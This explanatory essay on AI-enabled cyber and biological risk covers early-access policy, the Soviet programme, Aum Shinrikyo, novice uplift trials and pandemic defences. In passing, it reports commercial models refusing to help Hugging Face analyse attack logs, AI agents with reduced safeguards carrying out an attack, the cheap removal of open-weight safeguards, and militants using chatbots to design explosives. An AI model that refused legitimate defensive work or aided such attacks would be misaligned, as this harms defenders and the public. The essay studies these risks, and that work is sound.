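In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving a new AI to defenders first helps them considerably. If the defender has Mythos Preview throughout while the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's loss falls from 13.2 units to 9.5, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. Withholding the new AI from both sides does not create this gap, since both then have the older one.

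The company loses something for every week it delays public release. With the weekly loss the researchers assumed, the best period of early access is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks when there is one. They have no public data on the real loss and treat the length as approximate.

They also varied the estimated probabilities, and early access was still best in 80% to 95% of trials. But they varied the probabilities only as much as the five expert roles played by GPT-5.1 disagreed, and because one model played all five, the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction.

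The model leaves out competition between AI companies. The median leading model has stayed on top for only about seven weeks, so attackers could get something comparable from another company long before the 24 weeks are over. Commey's model allows for this. Defenders get a head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders take 1/*μ* years on average, attackers take 1/*λ* years, and early access lasts *τ* years. If both times are random with a constant rate, the chance of a head start is

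*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)].

The table applies this formula to 24 weeks of early access. The average times are invented.

| Defenders' average time to put protection in place | Attackers need 12 months to find a substitute | Attackers need 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 66% |
| 5 months | 56% | 41% |
| 12 months | 30% | 21% |

Extending early access does little for very slow defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A year of early access gives the defenders only about an 11% chance of a head start, which is roughly the most that any longer period could give them.

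Anthropic tried this approach by giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing before the public could use it. Mozilla's 271 fixes came from that access. They are the clearest published result so far, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Firefox is also a favourable case, because browsers usually update themselves, while a factory or hospital may run old software for years.

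The American government has tried to help with the later steps. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives and checks flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent, and passes them to the people who can fix them. It had begun receiving reports, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on repair times or harm prevented.

### Who has to wait when a company withholds a model

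Early access helps only the defenders whom the company selects. The company could instead release the model's weights to everyone, including attackers. Commey argues that withholding the weights can hurt defenders more than attackers, because a government agency or criminal group may steal the model or find a substitute abroad, while a small defender often cannot.

At Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year without release, compared with 50% of defenders. Releasing the weights at the start would therefore give the model to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If each gets equal use from it, release helps the defence more.

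Release can also help attackers more than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months. After a year, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Less skilled attackers, who could not have found a substitute at all, gain nearly the full benefit of an open model in either case. The company also cannot take the model back if release turns out to be a mistake.

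Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access followed by that kind of release in 31.3%, keeping the model under the company's control in 18.3%, and releasing it with few restrictions in 6.8%. Safeguards can be worth including even if skilled users can remove them, because they still deter casual misuse.

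These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, control was best in 32.3% of the combinations, almost as often as release with safeguards. The policies also differ in what they earn for the company, so a company that sells access to its model may prefer to keep control even when release would be better for everyone else. A company that wants its model to become a standard may prefer to release it even when others would bear the harm.

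The July attack on Hugging Face shows how defenders can be at a disadvantage even with access to leading models. The attackers were OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' recorded actions, the models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack material. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep their own model, checked in advance, for work that commercial models refuse. It did not ask AI companies to drop their safeguards.

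## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese forces killed many thousands of people in China with biological weapons during the Second World War. Confirmed deaths since 1945 probably number fewer than a hundred, even though people often call these weapons cheap and hard to stop. Most of those deaths came from an accident at a Soviet military laboratory.

One explanation for why biological weapons have rarely been used is that governments able to make them had good reasons not to use them, while the groups most eager to use them did not know how to make them. The Soviet Union is the largest example of such a government, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-studied example of such a group. If this explanation is right, AI is more likely to give such groups the knowledge they lacked than to weaken governments' reasons for restraint.

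### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and later estimated that the programme had employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

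The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect those sites. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet governments had long refused inspections on their territory. Western governments accepted the treaty without inspections, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value compared with nuclear ones.

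Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because the treaty allows research for protective and peaceful purposes, and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable laboratories and five of them are making weapons. Inspectors who recognise 80% of those five, and wrongly suspect only 5% of the others, will have about 54 suspects, of which four are making weapons. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

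### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected the laboratory, but it could not prove this. Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, and some Western scientists found it plausible.

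In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, led a team to the city, also in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Local pathologists had kept some of the autopsy evidence.

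So it took more than a decade to establish the cause of the outbreak, even though it happened next to an obvious possible source. Western governments also had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

### What a hidden weapon does to a balance

A weapon cannot deter an attacker who does not know it exists. To deter an attack with its biological weapons, the Soviet government would have had to reveal them, and so admit that it was breaking the treaty. Secrecy made sense only if the government meant to use the weapons in a war, or wanted them in reserve without having decided what they were for.

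The United States could not match the Soviet programme because it could not see it. The two countries were nearly equal by the usual measures, but the Soviet Union had an entire category of weapons that the United States had given up. This is a problem for the claim that each agent can keep up with its rivals, because an agent has to know it is behind before it can try to catch up.

Concealing military strength can also cause a war that revealing it would have prevented. Fearon's first explanation for war was that governments disagree about who would win because they conceal what they can do. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 10, and each would suffer losses of 1 in a war. Side B believes the sides are evenly matched, so it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a war and will concede at most 6. Side A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%, so it expects 0.8 × 10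 − 1 = 7 and will not settle for 6. A could get a better offer by showing B the weapon, but then B could prepare a defence against it.

Nuclear weapons are probably the main reason the superpowers avoided such a war. A secret biological arsenal could not protect Soviet cities from American missiles, so it did not make a war worth starting. The balance survived because the United States could retaliate for a biological attack with nuclear weapons, provided it knew who had attacked. Agents without some kind of second-strike capability would lack this protection.

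The lack of verification also harmed the United States, which had no way to prove that it had disarmed, and it gave the Soviet Union a reason to continue its own programme. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only when he visited the old American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American programme.

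Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

### A cult with money and staff

Aum Shinrikyo started as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should help bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

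Most of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had never questioned them in much detail about biological weapons, because those weapons appeared to have hurt nobody. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, reviews the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

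By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to cause mass deaths with botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, no one became ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

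Danzig put much of this down to a lack of practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The head of the programme had studied viruses and lacked this feel for bacteria. Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. In chemistry, by contrast, a trained person can follow a recipe.

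The cult was also badly run. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned the weapons and carried out the attacks, while ordinary members worked in the production buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for. Asahara set priorities on a whim. The people working on germs also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes. They began large-scale production without evidence that what they were making was harmful.

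Secrecy slowed Aum Shinrikyo's work and made it harder to get help. When the police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. It also avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. The Soviet programme had to hide from foreigners, but it had government support and could recruit from universities across the country. A terrorist group has to hide from everyone, so it cannot easily find an expert and ask what went wrong.

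Even so, the outside world made little use of the time it had to stop Aum while the cult's efforts were failing. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas, in March 1995. That attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

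### Two lessons from the same failure

Aum's record can support opposite conclusions. The reassuring one is that biological weapons are much harder to make than people say. Asahara came to believe this, and suspected that American officials had exaggerated the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their effort. Bleek thinks any one of several obstacles would have been enough to stop the cult, so removing one would probably not have changed the result.

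Later history fits this view. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent people predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years passed without such an event. The best-known biological attack in that time, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skills Aum lacked.

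That last detail also supports the worrying interpretation, that the main barrier is knowledge. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, told TIME that lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason why past attempts failed. Governments acted on a similar belief in the 1990s. As *CBRN Annotated Bib* notes, writers on terrorism repeatedly warned that the dispersal of Soviet weapons scientists could improve terrorists' chances, and Western governments paid for civilian research to keep those scientists employed. An AI model could advise anyone with access to it, rather than just the few groups a scientist can advise.

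How much AI helps an attacker depends on its effect across all the obstacles. For example, an attacker who must get past five obstacles, with an independent 30% chance at each, succeeds 0.24% of the time. An AI that removes one obstacle entirely raises this to 0.81%, while an AI that raises the chance at every obstacle from 30% to 60% raises it to 7.8%. The multiple obstacles Bleek describes are therefore good protection against a tool that solves one problem, but much weaker protection against a general assistant that helps somewhat with all of them.

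### The trial with 153 novices

AI models do well on written tests of this kind of expertise. On the troubleshooting test where leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with AI help scored 28% and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may have used older models, but the gap between their scores and those of the models alone is a reason to test whether good scores lead to successful laboratory work.

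*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test to date. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

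Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

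Hong and colleagues call this a modest benefit, which is a fair description for a single task but a much less informative one for a long series of tasks. In the example with five obstacles, a factor of 1.42 at each would raise the attacker's chance from 0.24% to 1.4%. The factors at the bottom and top of the interval would give chances of 0.05% and 30%. The trial also left out everything that happens outside the laboratory, including obtaining materials and equipment, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

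The participants were also beginners working alone and part-time for two months, whereas Aum had a team with some scientific training that kept trying for years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not give a random student a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but weak evidence about what a cult with a trained biologist could do with a better chatbot.

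### Bad hands or bad advice

If the novices failed because the AI gave them wrong answers, the next model may fix the problem, but better AI will help slowly if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with a planning decision, which a person can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this decision right, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

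According to the notebooks, many people had asked for the correct materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was about 41%, roughly twice as high as it had seemed. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

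If all 60 people who reached this stage had received a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill could have been a fault in the software.

Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the skills in question may be quite basic. Without AI, 55% of the novices in Hong's internet group succeeded at growing cells, a supposedly difficult skill. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed, but they were also surprised by how low the completion rates were. Tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier in some parts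 of the work and a small one in others.

### Tests with newer models

Study results depend heavily on whether people have to do hands-on work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the published studies, some of which appear here.

| Type of test | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks (2026) | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
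| Laboratory test by Anthropic (2025) | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
| Laboratory pilot (2025) | 10 | Slightly better, but too few people to tell |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | No significant difference |

None of these laboratory studies used a 2026 model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial with a newer model, but participants only had to write a plan, and there were too few of them for a statistically significant result. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

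Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, a rival's open-weight model, rather than with the internet. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing one more model makes things worse. But if every developer compares its model only with the last release, small increases can add up without any single release looking dangerous. If five successive models each helped 15% more than the one before, the uplift would double.

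### What the developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Both companies define levels of biological and chemical capability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. As a precaution, the company has treated its leading models as High since mid-2025, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

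The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that several companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than finding it, and Hong and colleagues did not find it in their trial with models from the same period.

Anthropic's 2026 documents give more reason to worry about skilled users. In a test described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, although the assessors judged no plan fully workable. In June the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold,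 which concerns novel weapons.

In making these judgements, each company sets the threshold, designs the test and decides whether its own product has passed, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it called the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A reviewer can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, but the available tests still fall short of an estimate of real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how large that gap is.

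The safeguards cover only models that a company controls. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) is an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology. Her team found that open-weight models were about as capable as the leading closed ones and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

### How long the barriers will last

Guerra also points out that information is only one small step. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, a working product and the determination to use it. That determination is rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who studies such risks, as saying that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it and "they're busy". The few people who do want to commit terrorism seldom have a deep knowledge of biology.

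AI could increase the number of people who have both the motive and the skills. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skills, and motive and skill are unrelated, an average of 0.8 people would have both. If AI raises the share with the skills to one in 100, the average rises to 80, even though no more people have the motive.

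Forecasters expect a weaker effect than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. The risk would double if, for example, a quarter of it now comes from people whom AI would make five times as dangerous, and the other three-quarters, from governments, experts and accidents, stays the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

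University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used several commercial chatbots in combat operations and to design explosives, according to the Irish Times. This shows that some terrorists will ask chatbots for help with weapons. Such groups are already familiar with explosives, though, so it does not show that they could make biological weapons.

If knowledge stops being scarce, defenders have to rely more on the other barriers. RAND's strategy has four parts: controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly to an attack and finding out who was behind it. The fourth is meant partly to deter attackers. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, says the country is still not fully ready to determine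 who is responsible for a biological attack. Better attribution would mainly deter governments. Aum avoided suppliers who might lead the police to it but did not give up its plans.

Governments have also had reason to hold back because a disease can spread back to the country that released it. An AI agent with goals of its own would not have this reason, but losing people to the disease would still harm it as long as it depended on them to run its power stations and factories. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence by October 2026 that an AI agent had ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. An AI agent that tried would need capable people or machines to do its laboratory work, and until it found them it would face the same practical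 problems as Aum.

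## Pandemic defence: how long it takes and what it costs

An attacker who solved those practical problems would still face whatever defences people have against an outbreak. The best measurements of those defences come from Covid-19, but they probably overstate how well the defences would work against an attack, because nobody was trying to make that virus hard to stop. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt says that the pandemic was an accident, wherever the virus came from, and that anything deliberate would be more severe.

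### From genome to vaccine

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and American government scientists settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Final-stage trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines begin | 198 |
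| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| Early November 2021 | Half the world's people have had at least one dose of some vaccine | about 660 |

Designing a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 took two of the 326 days needed to develop it. Someone whose own AI had instantly produced a perfect design would have saved only those two days. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it, and AI can shorten those steps only if it changes how people run trials and factories.

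Getting the vaccine to people then took about as long as developing it. Poor countries waited longest, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. More than two-thirds of those deaths came in 2021, after the first vaccine was available. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines still prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world would lose $13.8 trillion of output by the end of 2024.

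### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed cutting the time needed to develop a vaccine from 326 days to 100. The G7 governments backed the goal that June and extended it to tests and treatments. The plan is to do as much as possible before anyone knows which virus is coming. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and trial sites and factories would be kept ready. According to modelling published in 2024, a Covid-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths, or 11 million if countries had also invested in manufacturing and health systems.

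Preparation helps. In 2024, doctors in Rwanda began giving people a trial vaccine against Marburg virus nine days after the government announced an outbreak. But that vaccine already existed, and no one has yet met the 100-day target for a virus that was new to science. The response to the 2009 influenza pandemic came fairly close. American regulators approved vaccines within five months of the first cases, because manufacturers only had to adapt their usual flu vaccine, but most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

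Political support has also weakened. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest in 2020.

### How far an outbreak spreads in 100 days

If cases double every *T* days, they multiply by 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* days. The table assumes there are 100 cases when scientists sequence the virus.

| Cases double every | Growth in 100 days | 100 cases become |
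|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about a million-fold | about 105 million |
| 10 days | about a thousand-fold | about 102,000 |
| 20 days | 32-fold | 3,200 |

If cases double every five days, more than 100 million people will have caught the disease by the time a vaccine that meets the 100-day target is ready, and the vaccine will still have to be distributed. If cases double every ten days, the same vaccine will arrive in time to protect almost everyone.

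The calculation leaves out many things that slow an epidemic. People stay at home when others fall ill, and governments close schools and borders. Those who recover are usually immune for a while, and most people keep meeting the same few others, so the virus runs out of new people to infect. At a five-day doubling time, 100 cases would grow to more than the world's population in about 131 days, so growth has to slow well before then.

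These brakes can still be too weak to stop a virus from spreading quickly. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) points out that within 100 days of being sequenced, the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe, even though many of those people had already been vaccinated or infected. He expects a pathogen released in several places at once to spread considerably faster.

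Slowing transmission from the first day has a large effect on these numbers. Suppose each infected person infects two others after five days. Without any defences, 20 rounds of infection multiply the cases by about a million. If measures already in place prevent 30% of those infections, each person infects 1.4 others, and the same 20 rounds multiply the cases by about 840. If the measures prevent half, the outbreak stops growing. A vaccine developed after the release therefore depends on defences that were in place beforehand to slow the spread until it is ready.

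Esvelt's 2022 paper sets out a programme for building such defences. He co-founded SecureBio, the non-profit whose researchers studied the laboratory trial with novices, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers a free system for screening DNA orders. He therefore advocates some of the measures he assesses.

### Limiting access

The first part of Esvelt's programme is delay. He thinks tens of thousands of scientists have the skills to assemble a virus, which Aum's failures and the novices' results give some reason to doubt. But he says they don't know which viruses could start a pandemic, because nobody had credibly identified a new one by 2022. To keep it that way, he wants governments to stop paying for research that tries to identify such viruses, sign a treaty against the relevant experiments, and make laboratories insure themselves against catastrophe.

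He claims that identifying these viruses can be expected to kill a hundred times as many people as it saves, since most animal viruses never reach humans. That ratio depends on how likely somebody is to misuse the results, which nobody can measure. Scientists who do this research say it helps them prepare vaccines, and the 100 Days Mission depends on that kind of preparation. Prototype vaccines for a whole family of viruses require less of this research, because their developers don't need to know which member of the family is the most dangerous.

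Esvelt also wants every company that makes synthetic DNA to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. He estimates that universal screening would reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold. Attackers could learn what to look for from a public list, so a scientist who discovered a new threat would report it privately to the people who maintain the screening system, who would add it to the list among plausible decoys. Screening would not stop a government or a well-equipped group that could make its own DNA.

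Esvelt says these delaying measures would cost governments nothing and barely affect science. Steph Guerra of RAND sees more of a trade-off. She wants legitimate scientists to have the most access to the biological data that is easiest to misuse, with tighter limits for everyone else. However, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public data could slow research.

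Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that no American federal law required DNA companies to screen orders. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled a test order that good screening would have caught. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

Delay works less well against people who cannot be deterred, because they will keep trying until the barriers no longer stop them. Esvelt calls them zealots and counts Aum among them. He would not rely on threats of retaliation to deter governments either, because a third party could stage an attack to set two countries against each other. He prefers better attribution and wants countries to advertise their defences, as the United States has done with its smallpox vaccine stockpile. Even a zealot who wants mass death may give up a method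 that is certain to fail.

### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test detects only a particular pathogen, so it misses one that nobody has thought of. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft and searching for any fragment whose share keeps growing exponentially, a pattern every pandemic has to produce. The method could detect a disease like HIV, which spreads for years before people fall ill.

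Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide system at major airports could cost as little as tens of millions. A fuller system that also covered the environment would cost a couple of billion. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 came once every 50 years, the average loss would be about $276 billion a year. A system that cost $2 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing less than 1% of that loss.

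Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage is much less sensitive than testing for a known pathogen, because very little of that material comes from the pathogen. Greater sensitivity gives only limited extra warning. If cases double every five days, a system that can detect an outbreak a tenth as large raises the alarm about 17 days sooner, though the response then begins with a tenth as many cases.

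Parts of this system existed by 2026. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects samples from arriving travellers who volunteer and from the wastewater of some aircraft. SecureBio sequences sewage from American sites to look for unknown pathogens. But most wastewater monitoring still tests for a short list of known diseases, and nothing yet resembles Esvelt's worldwide network.

People also have to act on an alarm. The virus's genome was public by mid-January 2020, yet most European governments did not order people to stay at home until March. Esvelt suggests a phone app that would reduce the need for such orders by telling each user how many infections there were among their contacts, their contacts' contacts and so on. People close to an infection could then take precautions while others carried on as normal.

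### Protecting essential workers

A disease that killed most of the people it infected could also kill people who never caught it. If essential workers stayed at home for fear of infection, others could die from a lack of food, water and electricity. Esvelt therefore wants to give these workers protective equipment that they trust enough to keep working.

Esvelt has in mind a powered respirator, which uses a battery and a fan to push filtered air into a mask. It would have to work for untrained people who wear it badly, and be comfortable enough to wear all day. The workers who provide food, water, energy and policing make up about 4.6% of Americans, and adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the share to just over 10%. To be safe, he plans for one person in seven, at a cost of less than $300 each. In the United States, that would mean equipping about 48 million people for less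 than $15 billion.

The evidence for this part of the programme comes mostly from engineering. Esvelt calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might encounter as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a good powered respirator would reduce this to between one and six. That may still be too many for measles, so he suggests adding germicidal lights inside the device. The cheap, comfortable version he described did not exist in 2022. Hospitals use powered respirators, and simpler reusable masks cost tens of dollars, but no government has announced a stockpile near the scale he proposes.

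Defenders can buy respirators years before an attack without knowing which pathogen the attacker will choose, because a filter stops particles whatever virus they carry. Clean air has the same advantage over vaccines. An attacker might choose a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs don't work against, but would find it much harder to choose one that passes through a filter. Filters don't protect against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

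### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaner air protects everyone in a building, even if they do nothing and don't know there is an outbreak, whereas respirators protect people only while they wear them. The simplest methods are to bring in more fresh air and to filter the air already in the room. Aircraft replace or filter their air more than 20 times an hour, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from Covid-19 on board than in other indoor places. At that rate, it takes about seven minutes to remove 90% of the particles in well-mixed air. Matching that rate in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy.

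Ultraviolet light can kill airborne pathogens more quietly. Conventional germicidal lamps harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength, 200 to 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, but viruses are small enough for it to penetrate. Far-UVC lamps could therefore shine throughout an occupied room and disinfect the air between two people who are talking.

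According to Esvelt, every 1 to 2 millijoules of this light per square centimetre kills about 90% of the pathogens it reaches. The safety limit determines how quickly a lamp can deliver that dose. An American body of industrial hygienists allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin, while the main international body allows 23. Spread over eight hours, the higher limit permits a 90% reduction every one or two minutes, faster than the air system on an aircraft. The lower limit permits one every 21 to 42 minutes.

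Few studies have tested the safety of far-UVC, but the results so far are encouraging. In one, hairless mice prone to skin cancer were exposed to it five days a week for 66 weeks without any visible effect. Esvelt wants many more studies before anyone raises the exposure limits. The lamps can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so buildings may need ventilation or catalysts to remove it.

It is less certain that the lamps prevent disease than that they kill pathogens. Esvelt acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had tested how much they reduce transmission among people. Trials of germicidal light in real buildings are difficult because people also infect each other elsewhere. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear effect on its main measure of respiratory infections, though the total number of infections over the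 whole trial was modestly lower with the lamps.

Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion a year, or about $2,000 per worker. Judging by his figures, the lamps would probably have been a poor investment in 2022, when lighting 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people worked there, their infections would have cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have had to prevent at least half of them to cover their cost. At a tenth of the price, preventing 5% to 10% would be enough. Lamps have since become cheaper, but the efficient light-emitting diodes that Esvelt hoped for, which needed to improve at least fifty-fold, are not yet in general use.

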